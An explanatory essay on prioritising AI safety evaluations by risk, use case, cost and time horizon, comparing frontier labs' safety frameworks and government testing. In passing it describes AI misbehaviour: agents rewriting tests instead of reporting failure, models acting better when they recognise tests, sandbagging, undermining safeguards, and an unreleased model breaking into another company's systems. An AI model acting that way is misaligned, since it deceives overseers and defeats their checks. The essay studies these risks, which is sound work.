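# Prioritising AI Safety Evaluations by Risk, Use Case and Time Horizon

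## What it means to prioritise evaluations

An AI safety evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. Evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or staged situations and analyse its responses. Companies that build large AI models, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests before a model is released. Firms that build a product on someone else's model test the product. None of them can test everything, so they have to prioritise. Prioritising evaluations means deciding which tests to run, on which systems, when, and with how much effort. An evaluation planner is anyone who makes those decisions.

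Developers act on evaluation results. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a developer whose model is very capable at hacking or biology may make it decline certain requests from the public, and a developer that catches its model lying, or doing things nobody assigned, may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. The article also reports that companies concede evaluation cannot yet ensure that systems always behave as people intend. Prioritising evaluations therefore means dividing a limited budget among imperfect tests.

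### Capabilities, safeguards and tendencies

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the nonprofit evaluator SecureBio, found that an OpenAI model outscored every human expert on each of four sets of difficult biology research questions. OpenAI switched off its filters for hazardous biology queries during the tests because they would have hidden some of the model's knowledge.

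A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections hold. After OpenAI had released the same model to a limited group, SecureBio tested its biology safeguards with a different set of prompts. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and properly answered 99% of the safe ones; the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk ones. A planner needs both tests, the first to learn whether the model has dangerous knowledge and the second to learn how easily the public can get at it.

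Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. An evaluator might give an agent (a model that acts over many steps with software tools) a programming job whose automatic checks no honest solution can pass, and count how often the agent rewrites the checks instead of reporting that it failed. A weakness of such tests is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. This is a problem for capability tests too, but it affects propensity tests most directly because they are meant to measure how a model behaves when nobody is watching.

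Some evaluations also include human participants. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes uplift studies, in which researchers give one group a model and a control group only web search, then compare how well each group completes steps towards something harmful. The difference between the groups is the model's contribution. A question set cannot measure this, because a person may still fail at a task even when the model answers questions about it correctly.

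### What makes a risk large

Risk here has three parts, which are severity (how bad the harm is), likelihood (how probable it is on each occasion) and exposure (how many occasions there are). Bengio and colleagues want institutions to act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of risks, which treats exposure as part of likelihood. Separating the two helps planners because testers mostly observe the rate per occasion and have to find the number of occasions elsewhere. An error that no tester sees in a thousand attempts can still happen every day in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

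These quantities belong to a risk scenario, which is a specific path from a use of the system to a harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a risk scenario from a threat model, a broader category such as "AI lets people without security training build attack tools". In a risk scenario, for example, a talented developer uses a language model to write advanced ransomware quickly and sells it to several criminal groups. With that much detail, one can start to say who would do it, how often, and how much the victims would lose.

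The same model also carries different risks in different use cases. A use case is a system that particular people use for a particular purpose, with given tools and access. For example, a model that drafts advertising copy shares few risks with an identical model that has permission to alter hospital records.

### What evaluations cost

The burden of an evaluation is the money, computing power, expertise and calendar time it requires, and any intrusion it involves, such as a developer having to give outsiders access to an unreleased model.

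The cheapest kind of evaluation is a list of questions with short answers. Suppose it has 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill) and answers of 200 tokens. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices for an expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, and a cheap one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now fairly old. At those prices, running the evaluation once costs $22.50 on Opus and $0.13 on Flash.

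Agents cost far more to evaluate, because every step calls the model at least once and a single task can take dozens of steps. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the June 2026 cost of running three frontier models once through five agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. The prices range from $64 to $2,270 per pass, and a team tuning an agent may repeat the pass dozens of times. In the table below, the SWE-bench figures come from *EarlyEval* and the rows under them come from the Hugging Face article.

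| What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 short questions, one model (the worked example above) | $0.13 to $22.50 |
| SWE-bench Verified: one agent, 500 software issues, one pass | $715 to $935 |
| GAIA: one agent, tasks for a general assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench: one agent replicates 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, one run each | about $40,000 |
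| The same, eight runs each | about $320,000 |

The last row matters because agents perform inconsistently. Hugging Face reports that on one customer-service benchmark, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed consistently over eight runs. Somebody deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds needs the second number, which costs eight times as much to measure. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, repeats each of its 89 tasks five times per agent. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports only one run per model, following an earlier benchmark on which a run could cost thousands of dollars.

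Human time can cost much more than computing. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, built RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks with a limit of eight hours each. Hugging Face estimates that the computing for one pass by an AI agent costs $140 to $840. The comparison with humans used 71 attempts by experts, which would have taken up to 568 hours and cost about $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Uplift studies need a participant for every data point. At the same rate, a hypothetical trial with 100 participants working two eight-hour days would take 1,600 hours and cost $160,000 in pay, excluding supervision and laboratory hire.

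Time is also limited, mainly because outside evaluators get only short access to a model before its release. Running the tests is fairly quick. In *Evo-Harness* (2026), one full benchmark run took roughly two to eight hours with 16 workers in parallel. SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, before its release (SecureBio, 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, NPR reports that SecureBio agreed on five business days, cut the scope of its assessment to fit, and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, gives 20 business days as the minimum that is often necessary. A policy lead at Palisade Research, another outside evaluator, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice is common. The access dates are hard to dispute, but evaluators have an interest in longer access, so their view of how much is enough deserves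 somewhat less weight.

The resource that limits evaluations depends on who is planning them. A $9,500 test costs less than 0.02% as much as training a $50 million model, so a large developer is more likely to run short of time and specialists than money. Hugging Face argues that academic groups and public institutes reach their budget limit before their technical one.

Costs multiply across risks, model versions and uses. Testing ten risks on three versions of a model in four uses takes 120 tests, one for each combination. At $500 per test, which is close to the average in the nine-by-nine sweep, that comes to $60,000. Running each test eight times raises the total to $480,000, not including the cost of paying experts to read transcripts.

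### Four decisions in one word

Each number in that sum stands for a decision, and "prioritise" covers all of them.

Prioritising evaluations means deciding which risks to test for. Gekker and colleagues consider an official who must decide whether to allow a system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official cares about the coming year and one jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the official can drop the nuclear scenario before anyone writes a test for it, which saves all the work of testing for it.

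If a model has three versions and four uses, the planner must also choose which of the twelve combinations to test. Results from one combination do not reliably apply to another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises repeating safeguard evaluations when the developer trains the model further, adds a tool, or builds the model into a larger system. Planners who test only the bare model may not realise that they are also choosing which uses to evaluate.

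The next decision is how thoroughly to test, which covers the number of tasks, the number of runs and the amount of elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools or further training. Thoroughness adds informational value, meaning how much the planner learns from the test about the risk in question, but spending alone does not. Hugging Face notes that on one benchmark of web tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of public institutes, advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget, but does not settle whether less compute-intensive versions of a test count as good practice. The usual recommendation is to make effort proportionate to the risk.

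The sum leaves out timing. Developers usually measure a model's maximum capability after the main training and before they add safeguards, then test the safeguards afterwards. Some tests have to come earlier than release. For Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation, a check on whether the model behaves as intended, that can block the model's use inside the company. It comes this early because staff who give a model access to internal systems are already exposed to it. An evaluation that finishes after the decision it was meant to inform takes just as much work but can't affect that decision. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's national evaluation institute advises evaluators with few resources to settle first what decision the work will inform, and to begin with lightweight tests.

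All four decisions draw on one budget. With $32,000 and tests at $500 a run, a planner can run 64 tests once or eight tests eight times. Anyone reviewing another organisation's plan should judge each decision separately, because a plan can be excellent on one and poor on another. For example, an evaluator may have tested a dangerous capability carefully, but on a version of the model without the tools that customers will get.

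### Two meanings of "horizon"

Evaluators use "horizon" in two senses. The planning horizon is how far ahead the planner expects the harm that an evaluation addresses. For the official worried about infrastructure, it was one year. The task horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a task horizon of two hours at 50% succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Planners cannot infer from a task horizon alone when a harm will arrive.

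In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Such figures become outdated within months. They also depend on the budget the tester gives the agent, and METR (2026) points out that comparing agent and human spending requires a common unit, such as dollars.

The two horizons affect each other. As task horizons lengthen, the planning horizon shrinks for harms that require long stretches of unaided work, such as an agent breaking into a company network alone. Testing also becomes more expensive, because measuring whether an agent can do a day's work requires tasks that long.

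A baseline evaluation tests whether a system meets a minimum standard on harms that already occur. For example, criminals already use AI-generated text for scams, so a baseline evaluation might test whether a public chatbot will write a convincing letter from a fake bank. A forward-looking evaluation tests for capabilities or behaviour that are not yet present or not yet dangerous. Gekker and colleagues recommend setting in advance the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, and also testing around that level so that evaluators can see a model approaching it.

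A forward-looking test can become a test of present risk without any change to its content. According to OpenAI, Astra can discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with no human directing it step by step, if it has suitable tools and access. A test for that ability was forward-looking while every model failed it. People disagree about how much to spend on each kind of test, but a planner who never reclassifies tests will misjudge how much to spend on both.

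### Developers, regulators, institutes and deployers

A developer wants to know whether it can release a model and what to fix first. Because it can retrain the model or add safeguards, a test that locates a fault is more useful to it than one that only grades the model. The developer also wants to release the model, and it controls outside evaluators' access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to outside evaluators, so a developer's timetable shapes the evaluators' plans too. SecureBio responds by disclosing how long it had access and saying publicly when it considers that access insufficient.

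A regulator must decide whether to permit a system, restrict access to it, or leave it alone, and may have to defend the decision against a company that disagrees. It therefore needs thresholds that experts agreed on beforehand and results that others can reproduce. The regulator may run few tests itself. According to NAAIMES, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, which leaves much of the work to whoever does the testing.

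Public institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, advise governments and develop evaluation methods. Comparability matters more to them than to a developer testing its own next model, so they have a reason to run the same test on many companies' models even when the result for any one model would make little difference. The network behind the NAAIMES guidance has ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, and aims to produce measurements they can share.

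A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, usually cannot alter the model, but it decides whether to buy it, what to connect it to and who may use it. Singapore AISI holds that tests of a deployed system should fit its domain, use case and audience, and NAAIMES gives the example of a hiring tool. Say that 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong. One version of the tool passes 95 strong applicants and 200 weak ones, while another passes 60 strong and 10 weak. An employer worried about missing talent would prefer the first, because its recall is 95%. An employer short of interviewers would prefer the second, because 86% of the applicants it passes are strong. A regulator concerned with discrimination would want to measure whether strong applicants from one group fail more often than strong applicants from another, which neither employer's test would show.

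## Where evaluation effort goes now

Large AI developers publish policies that name the dangers they test for. Public institutes publish research agendas, and regulators hire specialists or set rules for vetting models before release. These documents show how evaluation planners have set priorities, but not how much money each priority receives. An organisation can also do more or less than it has promised.

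### OpenAI's entry rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for deciding whether a capability gets regular testing. The risk it creates must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the capability to the harm. It must be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy once it occurs.

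A capability that creates a risk meeting all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI tests for these capabilities in every frontier model it plans to release, and in any agent that substantially advances what its systems can do, even if only staff will use it. It retests an older model if a change, such as publishing the model's weights, makes the earlier results unreliable. Each category has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented means of causing severe harm and needs safeguards while it is still in development.

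The criteria filter risks but do not rank those that pass. OpenAI sets a floor for severity, requires a causal path but no minimum likelihood, and has no criterion for exposure. If scammers used a chatbot to cheat 10 million people out of $500 each in a year, the $5 billion loss would be far below OpenAI's floor. The risk would probably fail on novelty too, because scams were common before 2021. A cyberattack with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $300 billion in damage would meet the floor, even though its expected loss is $300 million a year, about a seventeenth of the loss from the scams.

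The rule is still defensible. A company can see fraud in its usage records and respond while the problem is growing, whereas a catastrophe may leave no chance to correct anything. OpenAI also says that its other safety work covers less severe harms, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. But a risk left off the list isn't necessarily small.

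OpenAI's Research Categories cover capabilities that miss at least one criterion but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for them, and to publish summaries where feasible, but it promises to measure only the Tracked Categories at each release. The table shows how OpenAI classifies each risk area.

| Risk area | Status in the 2025 framework | OpenAI's reason |
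|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Tracked | Meets all five criteria |
| Long-range autonomy; autonomous replication | Research | Threat models not yet mature |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests); undermining safeguards | Research | Needs better measurement, or could weaken protections against tracked risks |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Nobody can study it fully outside a classified setting |
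| Persuasion | Neither | Does not fit the definition of severe harm |

The nuclear row shows how much the measurability criterion matters. Few harms are more severe, but OpenAI cannot test for nuclear risks properly without classified information, so they have a lower priority for regular testing than cybersecurity risks.

Whether a risk can be measured also depends partly on whether anyone has funded the work of measuring it. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Our Research Agenda* that it has built a benchmark of 50 tasks for autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself across the internet and keep running. OpenAI considered this risk too immature to track. It would presumably answer that its Research Categories exist to fund this kind of work, and that a poor test run at every release gives false reassurance. This is reasonable as long as categories do move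 from research to tracking. If a risk stays in research for years, the company has in effect decided not to test for it regularly.

### OpenAI's rewrite

By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the framework, which dates largely from 2023. OpenAI announced the rewrite after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, though the company says it was tightening its standards more generally.

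On 1 September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The news of a rewrite and the first model at that level came about two weeks apart.

OpenAI's publications since then strongly emphasise how it trains and monitors its models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides safety work by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. During internal use, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour, and after release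 it protects against misuse and misalignment.

Also in November, OpenAI began letting four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring on its premises, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These subjects are closer to the Research Categories of 2025, such as undermining safeguards, than to the three tracked categories. Evaluation effort seems to be shifting from an almost exclusive focus on what models can do towards what they tend to do, though OpenAI has given no figures for how it divides its effort between the two.

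Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. It is less clear who at the company now sets evaluation priorities. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

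### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind tests for Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

The two companies were looking at much the same technology, so the difference probably comes from their definitions. Google DeepMind's definition covers a model that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Many small or uncertain effects can add up under this definition. OpenAI requires harm to be immediate or irremediable, so a slow shift in public opinion is hard to count, however many people it affects.

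In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, to find less extreme risks sooner. According to Frontier Risk's outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches one of these levels triggers a proportionate assessment and mitigation process before it reaches a critical level.

"Tracked" means different things at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so matching the labels would mislead a planner comparing their policies. OpenAI's Tracked Categories are its highest priority, ranking above risks that it cannot yet measure well or that matter mainly because they weaken other protections. Google DeepMind's tracked levels are its lower tier, for risks that are significant but less extreme.

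Anthropic's policy also began with capability levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the first version listed the mitigations required at each level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in February. It centres on Risk Reports, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and rules for external review, and an appendix contains notes on the older safety levels. Version 3.1 kept that structure in April.

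When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. General capability therefore determines when Anthropic investigates this risk, whereas OpenAI starts with a kind of harm and checks whether each new model has come closer to causing it. Anthropic's approach has the advantage of requiring an investigation even if no mature test for sabotage exists, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever writes the report.

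### An outside assessment of the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 54%.

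| Dimension | Best practice of any company, combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The last two rows bear most directly on priorities, and they have the lowest scores. In risk identification, most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown risks. They test for predefined categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Dangers outside those categories go undetected until somebody notices them by other means, however thoroughly a company tests the categories it chose.

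In risk analysis, all twelve scored below 25% on stating a risk tolerance, which is the largest combination of probability and severity a company will accept. Many thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI puts numbers on severity but gives no probability, so an outsider cannot tell whether it would accept a 1% annual chance of harm on that scale. Without a tolerance, it is also hard to tell when the company has tested a risk enough to move the effort elsewhere.

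Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they had written a commitment down, not on whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. A developer that tests widely but writes little would therefore score badly. The criteria also reflect a particular view of good risk management, since they follow a framework that co-author Siméon Campos had proposed with others earlier in the year. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now has a separate step for risk identification.

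I would expect nobody to score near 100% in a field this young, and the low totals matter less than the pattern.

### What governments choose to test

In choosing its research areas, the AI Security Institute favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse, and problems that a government-backed research body is best placed to solve. OpenAI's criteria include no equivalent of the third ground. A public body can sensibly leave a serious risk alone if a company or university is better placed to study it, so a gap in its programme may only mean that another organisation is doing the work.

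The institute works on six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence, and societal resilience (the effects of widespread AI use on the economy and society). Its list is wider than OpenAI's three categories and includes manipulation, which OpenAI dropped. For cyber misuse, it has built more than 80 automated evaluations. Security experts also probe models by hand, because the automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do.

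For autonomous systems, the team borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. It then splits each dangerous capability into smaller ones and builds tests for those. For security reasons, the institute withholds some of its methods and all details of its work on dual-use science, so the number of tests it mentions in each area does not reliably show how it divides its staff or money.

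The European Commission has hired outside experts on loss of control, meaning AI systems that evade human oversight. According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, it awarded contracts in late 2025 to METR; EquiStamp, a US company that stress-tests AI systems; and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI developments. The researchers will build tools to help officials judge how the risk from powerful models is changing. The Commission can impose large fines under the EU's AI Act, so it may eventually use these tools to inform enforcement.

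The case for spending public money here depends on how much is at stake. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, argues that the world should not accept even a 1% chance of an AI takeover to get the benefits of AI sooner. The newspaper also notes that other experts find such outcomes implausible.

METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and is one of the four groups now assessing OpenAI from the inside. A small pool of specialists is therefore advising both a regulator and the companies it regulates. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but both the regulator and the companies could miss a risk that METR overlooks.

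The United States has chosen a much narrower scope. Semafor reports that the White House discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic for evaluating cybersecurity risks, and is asking leading developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software. Thirty days include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that are often necessary according to the AEF-1 standard, so the time looks adequate for one risk area.

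The White House does not plan to publish the details. Critics point out that governments do not approve medicines by secret methods. Semafor's columnist replies that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the process is really meant to give the government early notice of new capabilities, some of which it would want to keep private. That would explain the focus on cybersecurity. It also means that the public learns nothing about biological weapons or manipulation risks from knowing that a model has gone through the process.

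### Orphan risks

Cybersecurity appears on nearly every list, while manipulation appears on only some. Maynard argues in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* that such unevenness follows from how companies define risk. Maynard uses "orphan risk" to mean an important risk that an organisation's safety work is not set up to address.

Maynard compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identified four filters that determine which risks stay in a framework a company writes for itself: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. The first two correspond directly to OpenAI's criteria. The other two are less visible, since no company lists low competitive cost as a reason for including a risk.

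His main case is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, graded persuasion from low to critical, as it did cybersecurity. The April 2025 version removed persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, and the company said it would handle persuasion through usage policies and investigations of misuse.

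In May 2026 harmful manipulation returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which gives it its own risk tiers alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet specific regulatory obligations, which Maynard traces to California and the European Union. He sees little evidence that manipulation had suddenly become more probable. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it.

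The chronology is strong evidence that law can change a company's list. It is weaker evidence that companies neglect manipulation in general, because Google DeepMind added it to its framework in 2025, although European law may have influenced that decision too. Maynard's paper is a preprint, and he developed it from a draft produced with Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which is one of the four companies he compares. However, the documents are public, so anyone can check the comparison.

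OpenAI's defence is that persuasion calls for society-wide solutions, such as laws and standards for tracing the origin of AI-generated content. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to respond but denies that this excuses OpenAI from testing. It argues that persuasion should have been kept at least as a Research Category. This limited proposal seems right, since OpenAI says those categories are for preparing for risks that do not yet meet the criteria.

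A more general reply to Maynard is that a gap in the number of tests is not by itself a misallocation, because the number of tests is a poor measure of effort. At the prices in the previous section, one uplift trial with 100 participants costs $160,000, and one pass through 1,000 short questions on an expensive model costs $22.50. A planner who spent the same amount on each would run about 7,100 passes for every trial, so human studies would make up a tiny share of the evaluations counted despite receiving half the money.

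Testing is also only one way to manage a risk. If influence operations are easier to detect in usage records than in staged tests, a company does better to hire investigators. When another organisation already tests for the risk, repeating the work may add little.

Maynard can accept most of this, because his complaint is partly about accountability. He grants that OpenAI's other work on persuasion was real, but it had no published thresholds, no responses fixed in advance, and no version history that outsiders could follow. Whether a gap is a misallocation depends on who else covers the risk and whether a test result would change anyone's decision. The UK institute and Google DeepMind both do relevant work on manipulation, though neither can set the conditions for an OpenAI release. The lack of commitments to look for unknown risks is harder to excuse, because a company cannot assume that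 someone else is testing for a danger nobody has named.

### Tests that cover less than they appear to

A risk can be on every list and still be poorly tested. Business Standard (2026) reports that a paper Anthropic published on 13 November criticises two common designs: single-prompt tests and scores that count only refusals.

A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect refusal rate but fails people in distress who need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance. SecureBio did this when it tested OpenAI's biology safeguards with both dangerous and safe prompts.

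Single-prompt tests can miss harmful requests that people approach gradually. In Anthropic's example, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals that the user is looking for vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and react to the answers. The tested model fails if any of its responses is inappropriate.

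Testing single prompts and testing whole conversations can give very different results. If a model answers 2% of messages inappropriately, a single-prompt test gives it a 98% pass rate. If the errors were independent, the chance of a 20-message conversation containing no errors would be 0.98^20, or about 67%. Real errors are not independent, and a persistent user who adapts to the answers could lower the figure.

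The UK institute's tests for criminal misuse had the weakness Anthropic describes. The institute acknowledges that they used only text, allowed one attempt per question and measured only whether the model complied. It plans to extend them. Anthropic also warns that test questions may have appeared in a model's training data, or that a model may pass by using a shortcut. More tests of the same kind would not fix either problem.

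Better designs take a lot of work. Experts such as psychologists and biologists have to help write the scenarios, and an automated judge usually grades the conversations because people would take too long. Such judges can give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer, and they may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning, so somebody has to compare their grades with those of human graders.

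The computing cost rises too, because the model has to reread the whole conversation at every turn. The earlier example used messages of 500 tokens and answers of 200. At $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, a 20-message conversation of that kind costs about $2.45, compared with 2.25 cents for a single prompt. These figures exclude the simulated user, the judge and any discount for repeated text. For about $2,450, a planner could run 1,000 conversations on one risk or 1,000 single prompts on each of 108 risks. The 108-risk plan would look far more comprehensive in a published list but would probably miss the romance scam.

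## Listing the uses and estimating their risks

Before any testing, a planner needs to list the risk scenarios and estimate roughly how large each one is. Without this information, the planner cannot choose between running 1,000 conversations about one risk and running 1,000 prompts on each of 108 risks.

### Writing the list

Each entry on the list should name a use, the people using the system, the harm, and the planning horizon. "Medical errors" is too vague to estimate. "A nurse on a night shift asks for a child's dose of a blood thinner, the assistant gives the adult dose, and nobody notices before the injection" is specific enough that a hospital pharmacist could guess how often it would happen, and an evaluator could write a test for it.

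Each entry starts from a use, so the list for a single model varies greatly with where it is deployed. Every scenario in this table involves the same hypothetical model.

| Use and user | What goes wrong | Who bears the harm | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's customers ask for refunds | The assistant refuses a refund that the shop owes | The customer | From the first day of use |
| The same shop | An abusive man poses as his former partner and gets her new address | The customer | From the first day of use |
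| Hospital nurses check doses | The assistant gives ten times the right dose | The patient | From the first day of use |
| A bank's programmers let the model edit code | The model adds a flaw that thieves later exploit | The bank's customers | Within a year |
| A criminal group gets past the safeguards | The model helps the group attack a power grid | The public | One to five years |

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tells developers to list foreseeable misuses as well as intended uses, and to look for harms to individuals, groups and society. It also includes correlated failures. If 500 hospitals run the same model, they may all make the same dosing mistake in the same week, which is a different scenario from a mistake at one hospital.

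Their guidance recommends judging how likely and how serious each harm is from expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Usage records are usually the best of these sources for estimating exposure. A shop that has not launched its assistant yet can count the refund requests its staff handled last year. After launch, the logs will also show uses nobody planned, such as customers asking the refund assistant for legal advice.

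Incident reports have more gaps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, found that cyberattackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can report only the attacks they notice. Sources also gave widely different values for the same statistic. Even so, cybersecurity has better records than most other areas.

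Reports also cover only what has already happened, so planners need a way to identify what else could happen. Murray and colleagues, some of whom work at SaferAI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk management, did this by systematically combining attackers, targets and methods of attack. Their five levels of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and four groups of targets, such as critical infrastructure, give 20 pairs before methods are included.

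They then narrowed the list, favouring attacks that had been common in the past and removing unrealistic combinations (hobbyists generally cannot attack critical infrastructure), near-duplicates, and attacks in which they expected AI to make no real difference. They kept nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They included two pairs that differed only in the size of the victim, to test whether AI lets criminals go after larger targets.

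This is a good procedure for a planner to copy, but it favours attacks that were common in the past and so gives too little weight to new ones. Murray and colleagues accept that wholly new AI-enabled attacks would need a different approach. A planner who uses precedent to rule out scenarios should therefore keep a few that have no precedent.

Planners should also list risks they cannot measure. OpenAI drops these from regular testing, which may be sensible when choosing tests, but planners lose track of risks that are never listed. Barrett and colleagues recommend recording such risks and tracking them by other means.

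### Exposure times likelihood times severity

The size of a risk is its expected annual loss, which is the average cost per year over many similar years. It equals the number of occasions in a year, times the probability of harm on each occasion, times the cost of the harm. Here are three invented scenarios.

| Scenario | Exposure | Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
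| Refund assistant | 1,000,000 uses | 0.1% per use | $50 | $50,000 |
| Dosage assistant | 20,000 uses | 0.05% per use | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Catastrophic misuse | One year | 1 in 10,000 per year | $100 billion | $10 million |

The refund assistant causes harm 1,000 times a year and the dosage assistant ten times, but the dosage assistant's expected loss is 100 times larger. A company that ranked its products by number of complaints would wrongly rank the refund assistant as the greater risk.

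Likelihood here means the chance of harm, which can be much lower than the chance that the model makes a mistake. An event tree shows the difference by following a first failure through each point where somebody could catch it. Suppose the dosage assistant suggests a wrong dose in 1% of uses, nurses miss 10% of those, and the pharmacist misses half of what the nurses let through. If every remaining error harms a patient, the rate of harm is 1% × 10% × 50% = 0.05%. A clinic with no pharmacist has a rate of 0.1%, so with the same number of uses its expected loss is $10 million. An evaluation of the model alone would measure only the 1% error rate, which is the same in both cases.

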